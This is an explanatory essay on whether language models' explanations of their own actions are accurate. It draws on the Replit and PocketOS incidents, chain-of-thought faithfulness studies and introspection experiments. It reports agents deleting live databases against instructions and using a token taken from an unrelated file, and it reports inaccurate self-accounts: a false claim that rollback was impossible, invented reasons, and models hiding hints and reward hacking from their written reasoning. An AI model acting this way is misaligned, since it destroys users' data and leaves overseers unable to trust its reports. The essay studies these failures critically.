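Drivers can be wrong about what their own feet did. In 2010 American safety officials examined the data recorders of 58 Toyotas after crashes that people had blamed on sudden acceleration. In 35 of the crashes, the driver had not touched the brake. In a 1989 review of similar cases, Richard Schmidt, a psychologist who studied movement, had explained how this can happen. The driver means to brake, but her foot lands on the accelerator. Because she knows what she meant to do and feels herself pressing hard on a pedal, she tells the police that she braked and the car wouldn't stop.

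## What happens when a language model is asked why it did something?

AI systems can also give false accounts of the damage they have done. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

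When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when some queries came back empty. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin recalls the agent also telling him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback and it worked.

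A log of the agent's commands could confirm the deletion and the empty queries, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion. Lemkin tested the claim about the rollback and found it false. But no log could show whether the agent had panicked. That explanation was plausible only because people often explain rash acts that way.

### The PocketOS confession

An agent did similar damage at PocketOS, a startup that makes booking software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential.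 It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and a single command deleted it in nine seconds.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its rule against destructive commands. Crane called the reply a written confession, and many reports repeated the phrase, including Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

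Crane and Railway disagree about how much damage the agent did. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the backups were gone too and that PocketOS had restored a copy from three months earlier. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway also kept offsite backups and has since recovered all the data. He says the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, so Crane was probably describing what he could see at the time. Crane also complained that every Railway token came with full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but admits that Railway's site didn't make it obvious which to pick. They agree that Railway carried out the command immediately, although a customer who deleted the same volume from its website would have had 48 hours to change their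 mind.

The confession is little help with any of this. As Crane quotes it, it leaves out Railway's missing safeguards and the agent's taking of a token from an unrelated file, which may have been the worst thing the agent did. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect a chatbot that had just played a part in a major mistake to assign blame accurately. Its writer adds that such a forceful confession would make them worry that the mistake was their own.

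Some of the confession is easy to confirm. Crane says that the rules it cites match Cursor's documentation and his own project's instructions, and that he never asked for a deletion. The agent's claim that it guessed is harder to confirm. The confession begins by quoting a rule never to guess, and an agent with that rule in front of it could easily write that it had guessed, whatever had happened. It might instead have treated the volume as a staging volume without anything resembling doubt. Crane would want to know which of these happened, because telling an agent to check its guesses does little good if it doesn't register that it is guessing.

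### Apologies for advice that ChatGPT never gave

Agents have continued to apologise. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologised. The blog AI Weirdness shows that a chatbot will apologise even when it has done nothing.

The blog's author opened a new ChatGPT conversation, with no chat history, and complained that it had advised a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for relying too heavily on superficial traits such as charisma. It also apologised for advising someone to trade a cow for three beans, which it attributed to optimism about the beans.

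Perhaps ChatGPT was only playing along with an obvious joke, as some people in the card-trick experiments may have done with the experimenter. The author therefore tried an ordinary complaint, telling ChatGPT that it had recommended planting radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it still said it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to do better with radishes in future.

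A gardener might well believe that. The author concludes that all such apologies are fictions, but the demonstration can't establish that. ChatGPT had no earlier decision to explain, so it invented one. Crane's agent really had deleted a database, and the command was presumably still in the conversation when he asked about it. Whether that makes its account any better depends on how a model produces an answer to "why?"

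### From the act to the account

A language model processes text in pieces, roughly words or parts of words. When Crane's agent was about to write its command, the text so far would have included its instructions, the task, the error message and the contents of files it had opened. The model represents each piece as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. velocityeleven explains in *Tracing Thought in Language Models* that some layers move information from one position in the text to another, which is how an error message can influence a much later command.

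This calculation gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software around the model picks one, often with some randomness, and the process repeats until the command is complete. Other software then runs the command and adds the result to the text.

Crane's question adds more text and starts a new calculation. The model can draw on everything visible in the conversation, including its own command. It can also draw on intermediate results from the earlier text, which the system usually stores to avoid recomputing them. Some of these results come from the calculation that produced the command, but the model has no log of which results determined the command. It also never tried the task with something changed, such as the error message, to see whether it would still have deleted the volume.

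Some of the cause may lie outside the model. Suppose the model gave a 70% probability to asking Crane for help and 30% to deleting the volume, and the software happened to pick deletion. An accurate account would mention that asking had been more likely. The model might instead explain why deletion had seemed like a good idea, because deletion is the action recorded in the conversation.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and some systems later remove this reasoning from the conversation, along with the stored results for that text. The model then has to explain its command without the text that led up to it, and it may produce a new explanation that fits the command as well as the original reasoning did.

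The user's question and the words the model has already written both shape what it writes next. In the PocketOS confession, the model quoted a rule and then wrote "and that's exactly what I did", after which a denial would have been very odd. An angry demand for a confession also strongly suggests to the model what should follow, much as the word "smashed" suggested broken glass to Loftus and Palmer's students.

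In *Do not yell at the language model*, an essay on the Replit incident, Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes makes further mistakes more likely, because the conversation then reads like one with an incompetent assistant. He recommends correcting the model calmly, or going back to a point before the mistake and rewriting the instruction. He doesn't report an experiment, so the effect on later mistakes may be smaller than he thinks. But his advice would also suit an investigator, who would get a less slanted answer by asking before anyone accuses the model.

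Training adds a further problem because companies adjust their models to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters can see whether an explanation is clear and convincing, but not the calculation it is supposed to describe. Their ratings therefore reward plausible explanations, and reward accurate ones only when raters can recognize their accuracy. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which makes their explanations easier to accept.

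### Is there really no connection?

When a language model is asked why it did something, its answer depends on the same text that led to the act, and it can also depend on intermediate results from the act itself. The reader of Andy Masley's blog who thought an AI's story would have "no connection to its actual computation" therefore overstated the case.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's earlier internal calculations clearly shaped its later text. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, they detected the concept of a rabbit in its calculations, and the finished line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the concept, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted the concept of green instead, the model wrote a sensible line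 that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme.

So a language model can carry something like a plan forward through its text. But using a plan to write a line is different from being able to report it. P.S., the patient who pointed to the shovel, acted on the snowy scene without being able to report it. A model could likewise have the real cause of a delete command among its stored results and still explain the command from general knowledge of why people delete things.

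Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to be introspecting when it explains a decision, because it produces the explanation by the same process as any other text, without information about how it reached the decision. The stored results weaken this argument because they contain some information about that earlier process. But the presence of this information doesn't show that the model used it in its explanation. Researchers have designed experiments to test whether models ever use such information to describe themselves.

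### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest mismatch between a model's account and its calculation involves simple arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

The researchers had traced the calculation and found that the model instead used two routes at the same time. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found no sign of the model carrying a one.

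Anthropic suggests that the model's ability to add and its ability to explain addition came from different parts of its training. It learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it developed its own internal method for doing them because no text described one. If that's right, its explanation described how people add because that is what people write when asked about addition. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of their participants' explanations.

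In Rosa's terms, carrying the one is a good reason for answering 95 but not the real reason. The explanation proves that 95 is right, so it is useful to someone who only wants to check the sum. But it could badly mislead someone who wants to know when the model will get a sum wrong, because an estimate can fail on numbers that a schoolchild could add easily.

This is one case, in a small model from 2024. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the calculation, even for short prompts, and can introduce distortions. Most adults can't say how they know that 6 and 9 make 15 either, and if asked to explain, they might describe counting on their fingers. But an adult who has just added 36 and 59 on paper can usually remember whether they carried a one.

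### Reasoning written before the answer

If accounts after the event are so unreliable, one alternative is to have the model write down its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This resembles the reasons that courts ask officials to record when they make a decision. It has the added advantage that the model uses it to produce the answer, so the written reasoning can be one of the answer's causes.

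A language model's account of how it reached an answer isn't always accurate. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and could see it working out the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. They then asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they supplied a possible answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that would lead to that answer.

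Turpin and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar problem without looking inside a model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to pick A on the next question, even when it was wrong, and the reasoning they wrote gave other grounds for the choice. When a user suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

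Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Companies have since trained models specifically to reason at length before they answer, which could plausibly have made them more open about what influenced them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

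Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that included it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same design to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, another that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, and another that the option came from a stolen answer key. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted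 answer in 10,276 cases.

Young had a further model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged that it relied on the hint. Across all 12 models it did in 69.7% of cases. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the figure at 82.6%. Young also ran a rougher search for keywords, separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user would see. Five of the models show how much the results vary:

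| Model | Acknowledges hint (Claude's judgement) | Acknowledges hint (second method) | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

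These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. The choice of judge clearly matters, since for the hint about the professor, Claude found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the second method found one in 97.3%.

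Models also seem to miss some kinds of influence more easily than others. By Claude's judgement, they acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the method. Young counts a hint as influential whenever the answer changes to the option it names, but models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, and a model that ignored the hint and changed its answer by chance would have no influence to acknowledge. Only 650 of nearly 6,000 answers changed to the option named by the hint about an earlier answer, so chance changes could make up a larger share of them.

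The results may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints, because every hint was wrong. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Decision-makers often rely on good information, and someone who disagrees with a decision may still want to know what that information was.

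On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and then systematically suppress it, but the figures don't require that explanation. The prompt asked each model to select one option, and a reply that gives only a letter leaves out all the model's reasons, including any influence from the hint. A keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor only to disagree. Whatever the explanation, if Rosa's bank used such a model and sent her only its final answer, she would probably never learn about a hint that had decided her application.

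Written reasoning is therefore better evidence than a later confession, but it can leave out the most important influence. It should be most informative on long tasks, where the model needs to write down one step to reach the next. A model can follow a hint about option C without mentioning it, but it would have more trouble finding a token, working out what it unlocks and composing a command without writing some of this down. Young notes a similar argument by Baker and colleagues, who think written reasoning can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the model's internal calculation.

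Crane's post quotes what the agent wrote after the deletion but none of its reasoning from before. If the agent described the volume as a staging volume in that earlier reasoning, that would support its story about a mistaken guess. If it never considered where the volume belonged, it probably invented the guess.

### Do these tests measure accuracy at all?

In a July 2026 paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests suit explanations that models write about themselves. Many of these tests involve changing the input and seeing how the output changes. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative and gives the word "terrible" as the reason. If a researcher deletes that word and the model still classifies the review as negative, the test counts against the explanation.

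They argue that this depends on three assumptions that don't hold for language models. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a single model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly, but a missing comma can change its answer. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. But a model may still call the review negative after the researcher has removed every emotional word, because it is relying on other knowledge.

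The first two objections are good reasons to run each test many times and to compare a meaningful change with a trivial one, such as the missing comma, but not to give up testing. The third is more serious. If the review says that the film was terrible and that half the audience left, either remark might have been enough for the model to classify it as negative. Deleting "terrible" then doesn't change the classification, even though the word may have influenced it just as the model's explanation described.

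The hint experiments avoid some of these problems. Adding any sentence to a question might change a model's answer, but that wouldn't explain why the answer keeps changing to the option the sentence names. However, these experiments are better at catching an incomplete account than at confirming that an account is complete. A model that mentions the professor may still have omitted something the researchers didn't think to vary.

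People find models' explanations convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which models' explanations of wrong answers persuaded readers, which one group of researchers calls "adversarial helpfulness". An explanation's plausibility also depends on the reader. A patient may accept a diagnosis full of technical terms that a doctor would recognise as nonsense. Researchers will miss this if they measure plausibility by asking the general public or by comparing the explanation with a single human one.

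Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge explanations partly by whether they help people make good decisions. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument to examine, rather than as a description of how the model reached its conclusion. A doctor could have a model set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, then decide for herself. Babic and colleagues recommend something similar.

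But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which returns us to the problem of measuring accuracy. The doctor can manage without a solution because she still makes the diagnosis herself. Crane's agent had already acted, and a well-argued case for deleting the volume would have helped him very little in deciding whether to give it access to his data again.

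## Can a model's account come from the computation it describes?

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method it could have learned from a school textbook. To test whether a model can report on its own workings, researchers have to ask about something it couldn't have read about, and they must already know the right answer. They have mostly done this by changing a model and then asking it about the change.

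### Macbeth chooses a flat

Morris's experiments measured how well people know what they weigh in a choice, and Plunkett worked with Morris to run a similar test on language models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. The models chose between flats for Macbeth, for example, and between refrigerators for Thor.

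The two options always differed on five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models were given 50 of each character's choices, 5,000 in total, but never the weights.

The researchers then gave the models new choices to work out which weights they were using. These closely matched the hidden weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In fresh conversations, the researchers showed the models two flats and asked how heavily they were weighing each feature on Macbeth's behalf, without letting them say which flat they would choose. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The correlation between the reported weights and those the models used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50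 for GPT-4o-mini.

If Macbeth had ordinary tastes, a model could describe them well just by knowing that most people like space. Random preference weights make that knowledge useless. The models also couldn't infer their preferences from their earlier choices, because each conversation started without any. But the training hadn't worked perfectly, so some ordinary taste might have survived it. To check, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices. Their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models used.

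Next, the researchers trained the models to report their weights, using the correct weights for 50 characters and testing on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so GPT-4o's reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation in its weights, up from 29%.

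This training also improved the models' accounts of choices the researchers hadn't shaped, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, because most of what we want to know about a model isn't something a researcher put there. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for Macbeth, because a model with no special training probably uses common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and could use it again to say what mattered. The training may partly have taught the models to turn common sense into numbers more carefully.

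### True for the wrong reason

Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose small flats for Macbeth might also have taught it, as a separate fact, that Macbeth likes small flats. The model's report of a preference for small flats would then be accurate but not grounded, because it wouldn't depend on whatever produced the choices.

Morris and Plunkett's *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025) uses the term "causal bypassing" for an accurate self-report that isn't caused by the state it describes, and notes that people give such reports too. Someone who reads in a popular book that everybody uses a certain mental shortcut can correctly say that they use it. To introspect, they would have to notice themselves using it.

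The difference matters most when the model changes. Suppose Rosa's bank trains a model on its past loan decisions, and the model learns both to penalise debt and to report that it does. If a later update makes it penalise her part of town as well, a report that depends on its computation should change too, but a stored description could stay the same, and the bank would keep sending letters that cite only debt.

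### Do deciding and reporting use the same parts?

Researchers have to look inside the model to tell these possibilities apart, and outsiders can't do that with GPT-4o. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment on the Qwen3 models, which anyone can download. They trained the models only on characters' choices, not on reports.

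The largest model learned to choose well before its reports of how it chose became accurate. Early in training, its choices fitted the hidden weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports fitted its choices with a correlation of only about 0.25. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, so the researchers had two versions of the same model that both chose well, but only the later one produced accurate reports. Smaller models never reached this point. Two of them ended up with reports that tended to contradict their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

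The largest Qwen3 model has 64 layers. By removing the effects of training layer by layer, the researchers found that the accurate version relied on information about preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They suspect that whatever turns information into words can use only what earlier layers have computed. A further experiment supports this, in which a medium-sized model that normally gave poor reports became much more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

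They mainly tested whether the parts of a network that matter for choosing also matter for reporting. They taught both versions of the large model about one new character at a time, storing what each version learned in a small add-on network. This gave them 32 matched pairs of models. They estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to the model's choices, and then to its reports.

Suppose an add-on had only three parts, which contributed 3, 1 and 0 to choosing and 3, 0 and 1 to reporting. To measure the similarity between the two lists, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 9. We then divide by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so each length here is √10 and their product is 10. The similarity is therefore 0.9. If the contributions to reporting were 0, 1 and 3 instead, the similarity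 would be 0.1.

The real add-ons had far more parts. Their average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. Martin would be doing something similar if he decided on loans using one file and wrote his letters using another.

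The researchers checked this by switching on only the parts of a model that mattered most for one task and measuring how much performance on the other task they could recover. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report about itself can be grounded. The test also doesn't require anyone to read the report, which could be useful when people can't check whether it is true. But an average of 0.34 is far from complete overlap, and the scores varied so much that the test can separate groups of models but not reliably judge a single one. When the researchers compared 100 characters within one model, similarity and accuracy correlated only weakly, at about 0.2. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its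 preferences correctly through a process unrelated to its choices.

The 32 pairs are also not fully independent. Every accurate model started from the same late version of one network, and every inaccurate model from the same early version, so other differences between those two versions might explain some of the gap. A partial repeat on Google's Gemma models found the same early storage in an accurate model, but not the long delay between learning to choose and learning to report. Each character's preferences were just five numbers, much simpler than most reasons people ask about.

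### Planting a thought

Researchers can also test grounding by altering a model's internal state while it is answering and seeing whether its answer changes to match. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He asked a model to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded the pattern of numbers inside it, and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He used the difference as a pattern for bread and added it to the model's calculations during a different conversation. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

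Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected word about 20% of the time when the injection used the best layer and strength. Lindsey reports that the production models, including Opus 4.1, gave no false alarms in 100 control trials without an injection. He counted a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own answer.

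Failures were more common. In one, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. He also warns that models embellish. For example, a model might correctly report an injected thought about shouting and then invent a description of how it felt.

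A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post suggested that the injection may just make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that answering "yes, I notice a thought" lets it do so. Lindsey then changed the question so that the model could talk about any concept even if it reported no injected thought. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials, which makes this explanation less likely.

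### Apples and other guesses

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 words on two large models that anyone can download. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of the injections, but it never correctly named more than 14% of the injected words. Llama detected up to 32% and correctly named up to 13%.

The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers injected. Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong answers, or 74.8%. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into an answer, while right ones came later, after as many as 43 words at one layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it noticed the injection about as often but mentioned the right word much less often at the later layers.

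Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The continuing injection then sometimes causes the models to answer with the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves.

There is some doubt that Qwen even notices the injections. With an injection at one of the more convincing layers, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains at these layers. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

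In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what a model has noticed when it correctly reports an injection. In Lindsey's trials, an injection was the only unusual event, so a model could pass by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but put a strange instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

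Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often classified these trials as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer for tampering with the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no tampering of either kind. Claude might do better, but they couldn't test it because only Anthropic can alter its internal state.

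They leave open the possibility that models can introspect, but object that a report can depend on an internal state without the model representing that state as its own. A simple rule could print "my thoughts were altered" whenever some internal number got too large, and it would often be right. To rule out such a rule, they want experiments in which it and introspection predict different answers, backed by evidence from inside the model.

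### Replies to the objections

Some of that evidence already existed. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), who include Lindsey, traced how a Gemma model notices an injection. When asked whether it notices one, the model answers no by default. Certain parts of the network that respond to a wide range of disturbances suppress the parts that produce this default. This is more complicated than an injection simply making the model agreeable, and the model gave no false alarms under several wordings of the question. Macar and colleagues agree, however, that noticing an injection and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms.

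The researchers also found that models may be able to report more than they normally do. Companies often train models to refuse certain requests and to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's internal activity associated with refusing, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it detected anything can therefore result from how a company trained it to talk about itself.

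*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026), made the test harder to pass by luck. The researchers altered a model's internal state at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model where the change was. The text stayed the same each time, and they scored only the first piece of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing. Three models had average accuracies between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% from guessing. One small set of components affected whether the model reported a change, and another helped select the position.

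Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it. They say a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting as long as its report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't just translate it directly into an answer. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for something more demanding, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Under either definition, giving a reason requires much more than being able to point to a disturbed position in a text.

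Other results suggest that the ability is fragile. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computations of eight smaller models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers ranked an altered run above an unaltered one 50.07% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a simple classifier that read the internal activity of two of the models directly could tell altered runs from unaltered ones, with 95.8% accuracy for one model and 75% for the other, so the information was present in that activity. A model that he had trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

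Zou and colleagues' models may have done better partly because the researchers had selected the layers, strengths and concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Small changes in such settings can make a large difference. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues asked a model which of nine sentences they had altered internally. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the alteration at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it six layers later.

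Rubin and colleagues also show why a high score may mean less than it seems to. They altered untrained networks with random settings and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. An alteration apparently leaves a trace that spreads even through an untrained network. A trained model could be relying on this trace to find the sentence, and the real causes of an ordinary decision may be much harder to find.

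### Are models as good as people?

Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models' correlations, about 0.75, are close to the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The table shows how much this comparison depends on which results we pick.

| Who reported | Whose preferences | Correlation | After training in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (Morris and colleagues) | Their own | 0.80 and 0.86 | Not tested |
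| People choosing films (Morris and colleagues) | Their own | 0.57 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o (Plunkett and colleagues) | Random ones from training | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o (Plunkett and colleagues) | Its existing ones | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, late version (Atkinson and colleagues) | Random ones from training | 0.83 | Not tested |

The people had no training in reporting their weights, so it would be fairer to compare them with GPT-4o before it had any. GPT-4o's score then, for its existing preferences, was 0.46, well below the figures for homes and somewhat below the figure for films. But the people answered just after making a hundred choices and could remember some of them, while the models had no earlier choices to recall. The people also had to weigh nine features, compared with the models' five.

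The correlations also don't measure quite the same thing. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person and averaged them. Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all the features of all 100 characters. They first averaged ten answers to each question, which removes some of the random error that remains when a person answers only once.

The two experiments also used different outsiders to test for privileged access. Morris and colleagues' observers had watched every choice a person made, but the original GPT-4o models were given none of the trained models' choices, so they were much easier to outperform. An outsider with enough of the choices can estimate the weights very well, since that is how the researchers worked them out.

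Plunkett and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is closer to the one on people. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples, and the first model's predictions were more accurate. But Lindsey reports that Siyuan Song and colleagues later argued that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and a model is most similar to itself. This explanation fits people less well, because observers who resembled the person they watched weren't any more accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access in models as mixed.

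### Explaining a single decision

Most of this evidence, like the human figures, is about what a decision-maker usually does. With suitable training, a language model at Rosa's bank might report fairly accurately how much weight it generally gives to debts or postcodes, but that report may not explain why it refused her.

Newer kinds of training mostly have the same limit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues gave copies of a model different hidden behaviours, such as playing down medical problems, and trained an add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on could expose a bad habit that nobody had thought to test for. But Crane's agent deleted a database once, and it may have had no habit of doing so for the add-on to report.

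In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues report something closer to an explanation of particular answers. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had learned from, but only while the two behaviours remained similar enough. This suggests that a model's explanations can change with its behaviour, which a fixed description couldn't do.

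However, researchers usually train and test such explanations in cases with one known influence, such as a hint about the answer. The LessWrong post *Training models to predict and explain …* contrasts these with cases that could have many causes, such as a model writing insecure code in a particular place. According to the post, no known training in causal self-explanation has carried over to a truly new kind of task. Plunkett and colleagues' training carried over to new characters and preferences, but the task was still to weigh five features.

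In one experiment, Lindsey asked Claude about a single past act. He showed it a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Claude usually apologised and called the word an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own instead of apologising. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word, or injecting the one for "bread" only after the reply, didn't have this effect.

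The trick resembles the one with the switched photographs, though an unrelated word is much easier to notice than a different face. Claude wrongly accepted "bread" as its own word, but the mistake is evidence of grounding, because Claude's answer depended on its internal state before the reply. It then invented an explanation for why the word had come to mind. So the model had some access to whether it had been about to say something, but apparently not to why.

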